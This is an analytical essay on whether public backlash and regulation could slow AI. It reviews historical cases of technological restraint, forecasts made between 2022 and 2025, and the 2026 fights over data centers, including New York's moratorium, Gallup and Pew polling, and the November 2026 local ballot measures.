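| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
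| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These estimates are one person's judgments, made without calculation after a few hours of reading on most of the cases. The estimate for the GM protests has more research behind it because Harrison studied them at greater length in *Go Mobilize*. Restraint succeeded in these cases, so their average can't predict what the next protest will achieve.

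Harrison originally defined the protests' effect as 100 percent minus the probability of the outcome without them. He changed the definition after a reader objected that an event that happened wasn't necessarily certain beforehand. Suppose a ban had a 40 percent chance without protests and a 60 percent chance with them. The protests added 20 points, but the original method would have credited them with 60.

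The German estimate shows another difficulty, which is that the effect of protest depends on which protests one imagines had not happened. An openDemocracy commentary calls the phase-out a direct consequence of the antinuclear movement, which sounds like far more than 10 to 30 points. Uekoetter (2012) stresses the Fukushima disaster, calling it the "nail in the coffin" for nuclear power in Germany. All three could be right. Merkel might well have closed the oldest reactors without the marches of 2011, but is unlikely to have done so without the decades of organizing before them.

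### Separating backlash from other causes

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the resistance, and other factors may explain some of the outcomes. Reactor orders fell as demand for electricity slowed, New York introduced minimum pay for drivers within months of capping vehicle licenses, and Golden Rice yielded poorly before any court stopped it. A technology already in trouble may also attract more opposition, since investors and officials defend it less firmly.

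Researchers can narrow the possible causes of a technology's decline by comparing it with a similar technology that faced the same economy but less opposition. In an invented example, annual orders for nuclear plants fall from 40 to 4 while orders for coal plants fall from 40 to 16. If nuclear orders would otherwise have fallen only as much as coal orders, then conditions that hurt both industries account for 24 of the 36 lost nuclear orders, and something specific to nuclear power accounts for the other 12. Those 12 would still include any orders lost to rising reactor costs that had nothing to do with protest. Utilities that gave up on reactors might also have ordered coal plants instead, which would exaggerate the gap.

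Another test of whether a restriction mattered is what happens after it is lifted. Uber returned to Austin as soon as Texas overrode the city's rules, which is good evidence that those rules had kept it out. Kentucky repealed its restriction on nuclear plants in 2017, but no reactor boom followed, so something else was holding utilities back. Companies' internal records would also help, especially forecasts and budgets written before a protest began. Their public explanations are less reliable, because a company may prefer to blame protesters for a project that was losing money.

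The best evidence would come from dozens of close local votes. Towns that narrowly pass a ban probably resemble towns that narrowly reject one, so a difference in construction between the two groups would most likely be due to the ban. Austria's vote on Zwentendorf was close enough for such a comparison, but it was a single national decision. Even with enough votes, researchers would have to check whether developers had moved their projects to the next town.

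## Forecasts of a backlash against AI, 2022 to 2025

Unlike people who study the fights over nuclear power or GM crops today, those who asked between 2022 and 2025 whether a backlash would slow AI didn't know the outcome, so later events can test their reasoning. Not all of them predicted public anger. Some argued only that restraint was possible, and others expected AI to spread slowly even without protests.

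### Grace's case for restraint

Grace addressed *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to people who feared that AI might destroy humanity but thought trying to slow it was hopeless. She published the essay on December 22, 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release.

Her main claim was that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped for years even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

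Grace didn't think a slowdown would require a world government. Countries with similar interests might adopt similar rules separately, just as most have avoided human cloning without explicitly agreeing to. In her view, opponents wouldn't need to understand AI either, because even badly designed rules usually slow things down. She also thought opinion could shift quickly, as it did in February 2020 when COVID-19 spread. But she gave no probability for any of this, and only tentatively favored trying to slow AI.

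She quoted a contrary forecast by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He expected that attempts to slow research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology and the jobs and cures it brings.

### Miller's moral backlash

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the boldest prediction, that a moral backlash would probably cut off AI's supply of money, talent and hardware. He argued this in an essay he entered on May 31, 2023, in a contest that asked how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. AGI means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Miller objected that most forecasts treated technical difficulty as the main obstacle and assumed that money, talent and hardware would keep growing.

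Miller started from the premise that people tend to treat harmful things as evil and to shun anyone associated with them. He believes this instinct evolved because it protects groups from threats. Two centuries of fiction, beginning with *Frankenstein*, had already taught the public to fear artificial minds, so real events only had to connect with that fear. He expected three main triggers:

- **Unemployment.** AI would take white-collar jobs first, probably within 5 to 20 years. Lawyers, accountants and programmers are educated and politically active, and losing their jobs would give them time to organize.
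- **Sex.** Deepfake pornography and erotic chatbots that imitate real people would offend religious conservatives and feminists alike.
- **Violence.** Terrorists or stalkers might use drones to kill, or hack self-driving cars to cause pileups.

Stigma would then make it harder for AI companies to hire. AI researchers were used to admiration and could easily move to cybersecurity or video games, so Miller expected many to leave once friends and relatives began to despise their work. Investors who already avoided tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too. If a small AI laboratory damaged the reputation of a parent company such as Google, the parent's share price would fall until it closed or sold the laboratory. Chip suppliers, cloud companies, banks and law firms might also refuse to do business with AI companies.

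Miller expected law to follow stigma. Governments banned chemical weapons after the public saw what mustard gas did in the First World War, and they restricted human cloning after people came to find it repugnant. Prosecutors could also use existing laws that prohibit endangering the public. If most people considered AGI evil, they would report colleagues and neighbors who worked on it, and governments would need less surveillance. He thought regulation alone would delay AI only slightly, but that stigma could delay it a great deal.

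This mechanism differs from the one in most of the historical cases, where opponents won by blocking a permit or persuading a few large buyers. Geoengineering is the closest precedent, since scientists' disapproval discouraged research for years, but few people made a living from geoengineering. The techlash is a better comparison, and it counts against Miller, since Facebook's revenue and research spending kept growing through it.

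One reader also objected that if Miller's argument about sex were right, the internet and video games would have been banned, and that he had ignored the enormous benefits AGI might bring, which give companies a strong reason to build it. Miller replied that researchers in behavior genetics and intelligence had also promised huge benefits before political hostility crushed their fields. But those fields had few paying customers who would miss them. Miller was confident that a backlash would come but much less sure that it would slow AI.

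### Heninger's nuclear model

Later in 2023, Jeffrey Heninger published the AI Impacts essay that uses nuclear power as a precedent. He was answering people who thought only a catastrophe or a tyranny could stop AI. Matthew Barnett, for example, had argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state.

Heninger thinks regulation could hold back AI in the same way it held back nuclear power in the United States. In his account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules until new plants were no longer profitable, a process he calls a regulatory ratchet, while the rest of the economy kept growing. In his thought experiment, someone told in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse.

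Heninger also argued that rules in one country can hold back a technology everywhere. Most innovation in an industry comes from a few cities, and if regulation breaks up one of these clusters, it seldom re-forms abroad. Other countries can copy what already exists but rarely go much further. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for instance, follows the design of an American one from the 1960s and produces less than a third as much heat. He concluded that it is easier to stop people from inventing something than to stop an existing invention from spreading. Most of his precedents are for pauses of about 50 years, and he stressed that effective bans take concerted effort.

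The nuclear case is weaker evidence than Heninger suggests, because slowing demand for electricity probably did more than regulation to end American reactor orders. A regulatory ratchet would be less effective against AI as long as customers wanted more of it. Another of Heninger's precedents, the treaty against biological weapons, clearly failed to stop the Soviet Union, which signed it and went on developing the weapons.

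His argument about control points is stronger. At several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. Leading models also need large amounts of compute, which is expensive and easy to track. Regulators would therefore have fewer parties to watch than they did with ride-hailing drivers or social media users.

### Is AI too valuable to stop?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, raises several objections to these analogies. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, because some countries have strong reasons to build them. AI that could replace most human labor would offer both military power and far more wealth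 than any reactor.

AI also pays back investment sooner than nuclear power does. A company can sell access to a model within months of training it, while a utility might wait ten years for a reactor's first electricity. At 10 percent interest, a dollar of debt grows to $2.59 in ten years but only to $1.10 in one. Delay therefore hurts an AI company less, unless it has borrowed heavily for a data center it can't open. Early sales also create users who would oppose a ban, as Uber's riders did.

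Grace answers that societies have forgone great benefits before. But in many of her examples, the benefits would have gone mostly to the public. A company could have collected only a small part of a strep vaccine's value, whereas AI companies can charge for what they build. Heninger replies more convincingly that politicians don't know whether AI will deliver what its promoters promise. They have heard similar claims about other technologies, and the benefits may come after they leave office. This argument would be weaker if AI's benefits became obvious.

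### Would governments race?

A country that restrains its own AI companies may fear that a rival country won't do the same. Miller responded in 2023 that the United States was the only significant competitor, so American companies could end the race by stopping. His argument holds only as long as no other country catches up.

Grace questioned whether racing made sense even with a rival. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. She next supposed that if anyone builds, there is some probability *p* that the AI destroys everything, which costs each player 10. The payoffs become:

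| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Wait | 0 | −10 |

Grace worked through the case where *p* is 50 percent. Building is then worth −1 if the rival waits and −6 if the rival builds, so each player should do whatever the other does. With her payoffs, it is best to build whatever the rival does when *p* is below 45 percent, and never to build when *p* is above 90 percent.

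These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, and human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of a project. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, well inside the range where both players build. But in her more detailed model, where rivals can use some of each other's safety research, a player could do best by going slowly even when AI that didn't share human goals had only a 7 percent chance of causing doom.

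Neither model includes voters. People who object to a data center or a lost job may block AI at home whatever their government thinks about its rivals. But a government that believes it is in a race has more reason to override them.

### Narrow complaints and leaky borders

Another objection was that people would get angry about the wrong things. One of Miller's readers predicted that misuse of narrow AI, such as deepfakes, would cause the anger. In that case, new laws would restrict those uses but not research on the most advanced systems. Grace thought misdirected anger would matter little if the goal was only to slow AI, because general dislike of genetic engineering had been enough to slow that field.

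The historical cases support both sides. European opposition to GM soy and maize produced rules that later covered gene-edited plants too. The techlash stopped Facebook's currency and its face recognition system but not its main business. The effect of a backlash on AI research depends on whether restricting the unpopular use also restricts something the research needs. A ban on sexual deepfakes would barely affect the training of a new model. Refusing a permit for a data center could affect everything that would have run there, including research.

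Restrictions might also fail if they aren't global. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Britain gave up. This precedent fits AI only partly, because Britain was trying to stop others from copying machines that already existed, which Heninger had conceded is the harder task.

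Better software would make a ban harder to enforce over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates from computer vision of how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls by half: every 9 months or every 16. They also put the halving time for hardware prices at about 2.5 years. If those rates held for five years, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to

$1 billion ÷ (2^(60/9) × 2^2) ≈ $2.5 million,

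or to about $19 million at the slower rate for software. A rule that initially applied to a handful of giant companies would then have to cover thousands of smaller ones. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the human brain shows how little energy and data intelligence needs in principle, so enforcement could eventually require surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

Heninger replied that these trends wouldn't continue through a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. That is plausible for a pause on research everywhere. But a pause on only the largest training runs would give researchers a strong incentive to make smaller runs more efficient.

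### Regulation and explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as world output rising to more than 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. They considered it "unlikely", which on their scale means a probability of 10 to 33 percent, that regulation would prevent such growth once AI could replace most human labor. A backlash could still have large effects without preventing explosive growth. They accepted that regulation might delay AI's effects, but doubted it could do so for several decades.

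They also estimated how much output could grow if some work stayed in human hands, as it might if laws reserved certain jobs for people. Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI can't take over, and suppose that AI makes everything else almost free. People move to the remaining tasks, and output grows by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*).

Here *ρ* is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest, and a lower value means a worse bottleneck. If people keep a quarter of all tasks and *ρ* is −2, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, output still grows 8-fold. If they keep a tenth and *ρ* is −1, it grows 100-fold.

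Laws that protect some jobs might therefore limit growth less than their supporters expect. But a backlash could still prevent explosive growth by spreading adoption over more years, even if every restriction eventually failed. An 8-fold increase over eight years is about 30 percent a year, while the same increase over 20 years is about 11 percent a year.

They based their estimate on judgment rather than calculation. They found few historical attempts to regulate anything that could raise output tenfold, and they left open whether more valuable technologies face shorter delays.

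### Slow adoption without a backlash

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected a slow transformation for more ordinary reasons. They found that in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as predicting crime or child abuse, most organizations still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its maker tested it but performed poorly in practice. According to Prospect, they think AI will take decades to transform most fields.

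Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into four stages. Researchers develop a new capability, companies build products with it, early users try them, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so speeding up the first doesn't guarantee that the whole process will finish sooner. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, and stressed that this didn't depend on AI progress stalling.

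They noted, as evidence of slow adoption, that about 12 percent of doctors in a 2024 survey had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. They also reported that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models' release. These figures show that people don't always use the tools they have access to, but the figures are weaker evidence about the future, since a year is a short time and a better or simpler product could change habits quickly.

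Most of these speed limits aren't backlash, so slow adoption alone won't show that opponents caused it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account also suggests why resistance might form before AI has changed much. People had years to get used to the internet, as computers became cheaper and connections faster. New AI features reach hundreds of millions of people at once, so users must keep deciding whether to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel much faster than it is. That feeling could help to provoke a backlash, though they don't predict that it will.

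*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that a slow start doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies, since a gradual change can still be unlike any before it. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't refute the prediction that AI's early effects will be slow.

### What each forecast implies for late 2026

None of these forecasts named 2026 as a deadline. Miller's ran to 2043, and Heninger was considering pauses lasting decades. Evidence from late 2026 can show whether the early steps have happened, but not whether AI will eventually stall. The table adds Leicht's argument from April 2025 that fast progress slows itself.

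| Forecast | What it implies by late 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, by December 2022 | The public favors AI research, and attempts to slow it fail | Broad support for restrictions, some of which pass |
| Grace, December 2022 | Similar limits appear in different places without a treaty, and even clumsy ones slow AI | Limits stay rare, or companies easily avoid them |
| Miller, May 2023 | Job losses or scandals cause moral outrage, and researchers, investors and suppliers begin to leave | People get angry, but hiring and investment keep growing |
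| Erdil and Besiroglu, September 2023 | Governments treat AI as a strategic asset, and restrictions delay it without stopping it | Major powers jointly enforce strict limits |
| Heninger, 2023 | Rules accumulate and make advanced AI more expensive to develop, and the lost work doesn't reappear abroad | Governments loosen rules, or development moves to other countries |
| Leicht, April 2025 | Faster progress brings more public anger, which hurts sales and then slows research | Sales and capabilities both accelerate despite the anger |
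| Narayanan and Kapoor, April and September 2025 | Capabilities improve quickly, but hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions change slowly | AI takes over high-stakes work within a year or two |

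## Resistance to AI, 2023 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people were organizing against AI within weeks. In December, illustrators covered the front page of ArtStation, a site where they display their work, with the same anti-AI image because companies had trained image generators on their pictures without asking. Three artists sued the makers of those generators in January 2023. Of the earlier technologies, only American nuclear power met organized opposition sooner, before its first plant opened.

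No American state halted the building of AI's infrastructure until July 2026, about 43 months after ChatGPT's release.

| Date | Event | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Artists protest on ArtStation | Under 1 |
| March 22, 2023 | Open letter calls for a pause in AI development | 4 |
| March 31, 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator acts against ChatGPT | 4 |
| September 27, 2023 | Hollywood writers end their strike with limits on AI | 10 |
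| July 1, 2025 | US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | 31 |
| April 2026 | Maine's legislature approves a data center moratorium, which the governor vetoes | About 40 |
| June 4, 2026 | New York's legislature passes a moratorium bill | 42 |
| July 14, 2026 | New York's governor orders a narrower moratorium | 43 |
| November 3, 2026 | Voters side against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests | 47 |

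ChatGPT's release is a convenient starting date because most people first encountered this kind of AI then, but OpenAI had sold access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. Counting from GPT-3's commercial release would add about two and a half years to every figure in the table.

### Letters, regulators and strikes

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Its signers wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had founded an AI company, xAI, the month the letter was published. No laboratory paused. The signers had no way to force a pause and could only appeal to companies that were competing with one another.

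Nine days after the letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. Service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check. The order was the first binding restriction, but the regulator was applying an existing privacy law and no public campaign had pushed it to act, so this was closer to ordinary regulation than to backlash.

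Hollywood's unions won the first restriction that clearly came from organized opponents. Screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July. Both were mainly fighting over pay, but they also demanded limits on AI. Under the writers' contract, studios can't require a writer to use AI or treat AI-written text as source material, which would have let them pay writers less for adapting it. The actors' contract requires consent and payment before a studio can use a digital replica of a performer. The unions had most of the advantages Mokyr listed, including scarce skills, an established organization and experience of collective action, and they bargained with only a few large employers. But their contracts covered only one industry's use of AI and did nothing to slow the development of new models.

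Politicians who tried to restrict the most capable models achieved less. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, without limiting what they can build.

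### How the fight moved to data centers

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release ChatGPT, but a company that wants to build a data center usually needs a zoning decision, environmental permits for its generators, a water supply and a connection to the electric grid. Local councils, state agencies and utility commissions make many of these decisions in public, and the officials often need the same residents' votes at the next election. Opponents can win without proving anything about AI, by arguing about noise or water, which councils already have the power to regulate.

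The earliest American fights over data centers had little to do with AI. Prince William County, Virginia, was planning a huge data center complex next to a Civil War battlefield before ChatGPT existed. In June 2023 the chair of the county board, who supported the project, lost her party's primary to an opponent of it. The outgoing board approved the complex that December anyway, and in August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county hadn't given proper public notice.

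In 2024 xAI opened a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines. People in nearby, mostly Black neighborhoods objected to the pollution. Mahoney writes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that Black environmental organizers had been fighting data centers for years before the 2026 elections made the issue widely known. In the fall of 2026 Memphis chose a short pause on new data centers over a one-year moratorium, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

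*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Many of these places had no project to stop. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments restricting data centers before any developer had applied to build one. In the Uber case the order was reversed, with the company arriving first and regulators having to catch up. Because many bans had no project to stop, the number of bans is a poor measure of their effect. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (Tom's Hardware) puts the combined capacity of the three delayed projects at 2.3 gigawatts.

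### What opponents object to

In April 2026 Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about effects on local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share worried about costs, such as higher utility bills.

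The complaint about bills has a real basis in some regions. The largest American grid operator, PJM, which serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to make sure that enough power plants will be available at times of peak demand. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. If a household needs 2 kilowatts, or 0.002 megawatts, at the peak, the annual cost of reserving that much capacity rises from

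0.002 × $28.92 × 365 ≈ $21

to about $197. The grid's independent monitor attributed 63 percent of the total cost of the second auction to existing and expected data centers. Retiring power plants and changes to the auction rules also raised the price, and bills depend on much besides capacity. But households paid more for buildings that other companies owned, and many of those buildings didn't exist yet.

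Electricity bills made data centers an election issue in Georgia, where voters elect the Public Service Commission, which sets rates. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 and a third in 2026, which gave them control of a body Republicans had run for decades, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). State rate cases had played a similar role in the fight over the Seabrook nuclear reactor.

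Tax breaks and secrecy add to the anger. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state almost $3.3 billion, while some rural districts are closing schools. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may learn about a project, or the company behind it, only shortly before the vote. This happened in Tucson, Arizona, with a complex meant for Amazon, and the city council unanimously rejected the project in August 2025. The developer then pursued it outside the city's control.

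Jobs matter to both supporters and opponents of data centers. In Gallup's survey, 55 percent of those who wanted a local data center cited employment. A finished data center employs few people for its size, but building one takes many workers, so building trades unions have opposed moratoriums, unlike the Hollywood unions that organized against AI. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, objected only to the freeze in New York's bill, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*.

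Concerns about AI itself rank low among opponents' reasons. Gallup says they account for most of the opposition not explained by resources, pollution, quality of life or costs. The survey may understate them, because someone who fears for their job or dislikes chatbots might give water as the reason, knowing that a council can act on it. But few opponents seem to be trying to stop AI from becoming more capable.

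Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) that "AI" names no single technology. They note that posters at protests show everything from killer robots to surveillance cameras to statistics on chatbots' water use. In their view, protests against AI as a whole therefore support the companies' own stories about how powerful their products are, and laws aimed at it will fail. The argument is stronger for laws about AI than for opposition to data centers. A county that refuses a building permit doesn't have to define AI, and its refusal stops everything that would have run inside, whether a chatbot, a research project or a payroll system.

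Opponents' motives matter more for how long a restriction lasts. If a developer brings its own power supply, recycles its cooling water and pays for a new school, people who objected to electricity bills and water use may drop their opposition. Those concessions give people who object to more capable AI no reason to drop theirs.

### What the polls measure

In a Gallup survey of Americans conducted from March 2 to 18, 2026, 71 percent opposed building a data center for AI in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Only 7 percent were strongly in favor. Asked the same about a nuclear power plant, 53 percent were opposed, and opposition to local nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Most respondents presumably had neither project planned nearby, so both answers are partly hypothetical.

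Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, though 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. City dwellers and rural residents gave similar answers. People who worried about the environment were 26 percentage points more likely to oppose a data center than those who didn't, while the gap for people who worried about the supply and price of energy was only 8 points.

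HotHardware reports that opposition to data centers grew from about 47 percent in late 2025 to about 70 percent in March 2026. But Gallup first asked about data centers in March, so the earlier figure must come from a different survey, and the two figures don't establish a 23-point rise.

Pew Research Center has better evidence on how opinion of AI itself has changed. It has repeatedly asked samples of about 5,000 to 11,000 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew asked in separate surveys whether people had ever used ChatGPT.

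| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Had ever used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Public concern about AI jumped in the first months after ChatGPT's release, then stayed level for two years while the share of people who had used ChatGPT nearly doubled. People kept using a product they had doubts about, as they had with Facebook.

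General unease about AI was therefore as common in 2023, when few towns were fighting data centers, as in 2025, when many were. Something else must have turned that unease into action, most likely the construction boom and rising electric bills, which gave people a nearby target and a personal reason to oppose it.

### Statewide moratoriums in 2026

In April 2026, Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 14 state legislatures had considered bills to restrict new data centers by July. Nearly all the limits in force at that point were municipal.

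New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, had said that municipalities should decide the matter. On July 14 she issued an executive order instead of signing the bill. The order differs considerably from the bill, as DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains, though news reports often confuse the two.

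| | Executive order | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers paused | 50 megawatts and above | 20 megawatts and above |
| Length | Up to a year, ending when the state finishes its review | One year |
| Projects spared | Those whose state permit applications were already complete | Those already under construction |
| Further duties | State agencies to propose them | Rules on renewable power, labor, public hearings and payments to host communities |
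| Status on December 2, 2026 | In force | Not signed |

The order stops only certain permits from the state's environmental agency, so towns can still issue their own. Both measures exempt facilities used mainly for research, education or medicine, as well as Empire AI, a consortium that Hochul launched to give researchers in the state more computing power. New York is pausing large commercial data centers while building one for AI research, which suggests that its aim is not to hold back AI's abilities.

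New York had four very large, or "hyperscale", data centers operating when Hochul signed the order, and developers had applied to build 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The state is a small market. It and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centers at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. But Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought other states would follow New York.

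The bill then stalled. Its provisions include a requirement that large data centers get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) described the bill in late July as on hold while the order was in effect. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was still on its way to the governor on December 2, when its supporters rallied to demand that she sign it.

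They were in a hurry because the order expires once the state completes its environmental review. A narrower review would take less time and so could shorten the moratorium. Climate Families NY's *Gov. Hochul*, a call to join the rally, accuses the governor of rushing the review. In early November, 24 groups had complained that the draft plan dealt mostly with connecting data centers to the grid and neglected bills, air, water and noise, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026) reports that Senator Liz Krueger and 55 other legislators also asked for more time for public comment and for hearings across the state.

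Other governors hesitated at first, but Oregon's Tina Kotek has since asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits. DCD calls the result a de facto moratorium and notes that she had already barred projects involving state land (*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). DCD also reported in October that a state senator had proposed a three-year moratorium in Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

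A statewide moratorium in Texas would matter more than New York's because so much new construction is planned in Texas. In July Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, called on the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, to halt data centers until the legislature could meet. By August the state was auditing proposed projects. Hinojosa then campaigned on a moratorium that would last until legislators had dealt with water, electricity, air and property rights. They would do so in a session that ends in mid-2027.

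### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers. They favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis by the election reference site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for large developments.

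Reports from the morning after give a lower number. Curi (2026), in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*, wrote that about two dozen restrictive measures appeared to have passed. Her count came from early returns and left out votes in which data centers lost because a measure that would have helped them failed. Bonatesta's later tally includes both:

- **Voters approved 27 restrictive measures.** They consisted of 5 full bans, 12 partial bans, 3 six-month moratoriums, 2 zoning rules, 2 requirements for voter approval, 1 requirement for financial guarantees and 2 non-binding statements of opposition.
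- **Voters defeated 13 measures favorable to data centers.** Seven were non-binding statements of support. The others would have rezoned land, permitted data centers at a particular site or upheld terms for negotiating with a developer.

Nine of the 40 results were therefore advisory. The six local votes held earlier in the year had also gone against data centers, and voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide three more measures in December.

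The 98 percent figure can't be generalized to all American towns, because places hold such votes when a project or a local campaign has already made the subject controversial, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. The grassroots group Conserve Ohio backed ten of them and won all ten. Still, opinion across the state was similar. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

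Several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. These margins show strong support, but they won't help researchers who need nearly tied votes to measure how a ban affects construction.

Hinojosa won in Texas. Georgia and Maine also elected governors who had called for a pause in construction, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree. According to Curi, the winners in Ohio favor restrictions too, though most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

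These victories shouldn't be credited to the data center issue. Democrats gained more than 250 state legislative seats nationwide in an election dominated by the cost of living, and Ruddock herself cautions that single issues rarely decide statewide races. The local measures are better evidence of voters' views because voters were deciding on data centers and little else. Voters also didn't oppose the technology industry on everything. A proposed tax on California's billionaires, which many technology executives opposed, appeared headed for defeat.

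### How the industry responded

Before the election, AI investors and executives funded a political action committee called Leading the Future. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The committee and its affiliates spent millions of dollars on races around the country. One affiliate, Build American AI, focused on Ohio, where the winning Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown, had called his opponent "the face of data centers". Ruddock judges that the spending achieved little.

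Uber and its allies had spent heavily on Proposition 22 and won. But they were defending a service that millions of Californians used and that might have become more expensive if they lost. A resident who votes against a data center, by contrast, can keep using ChatGPT, which will run somewhere else. The AI industry was also divided. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

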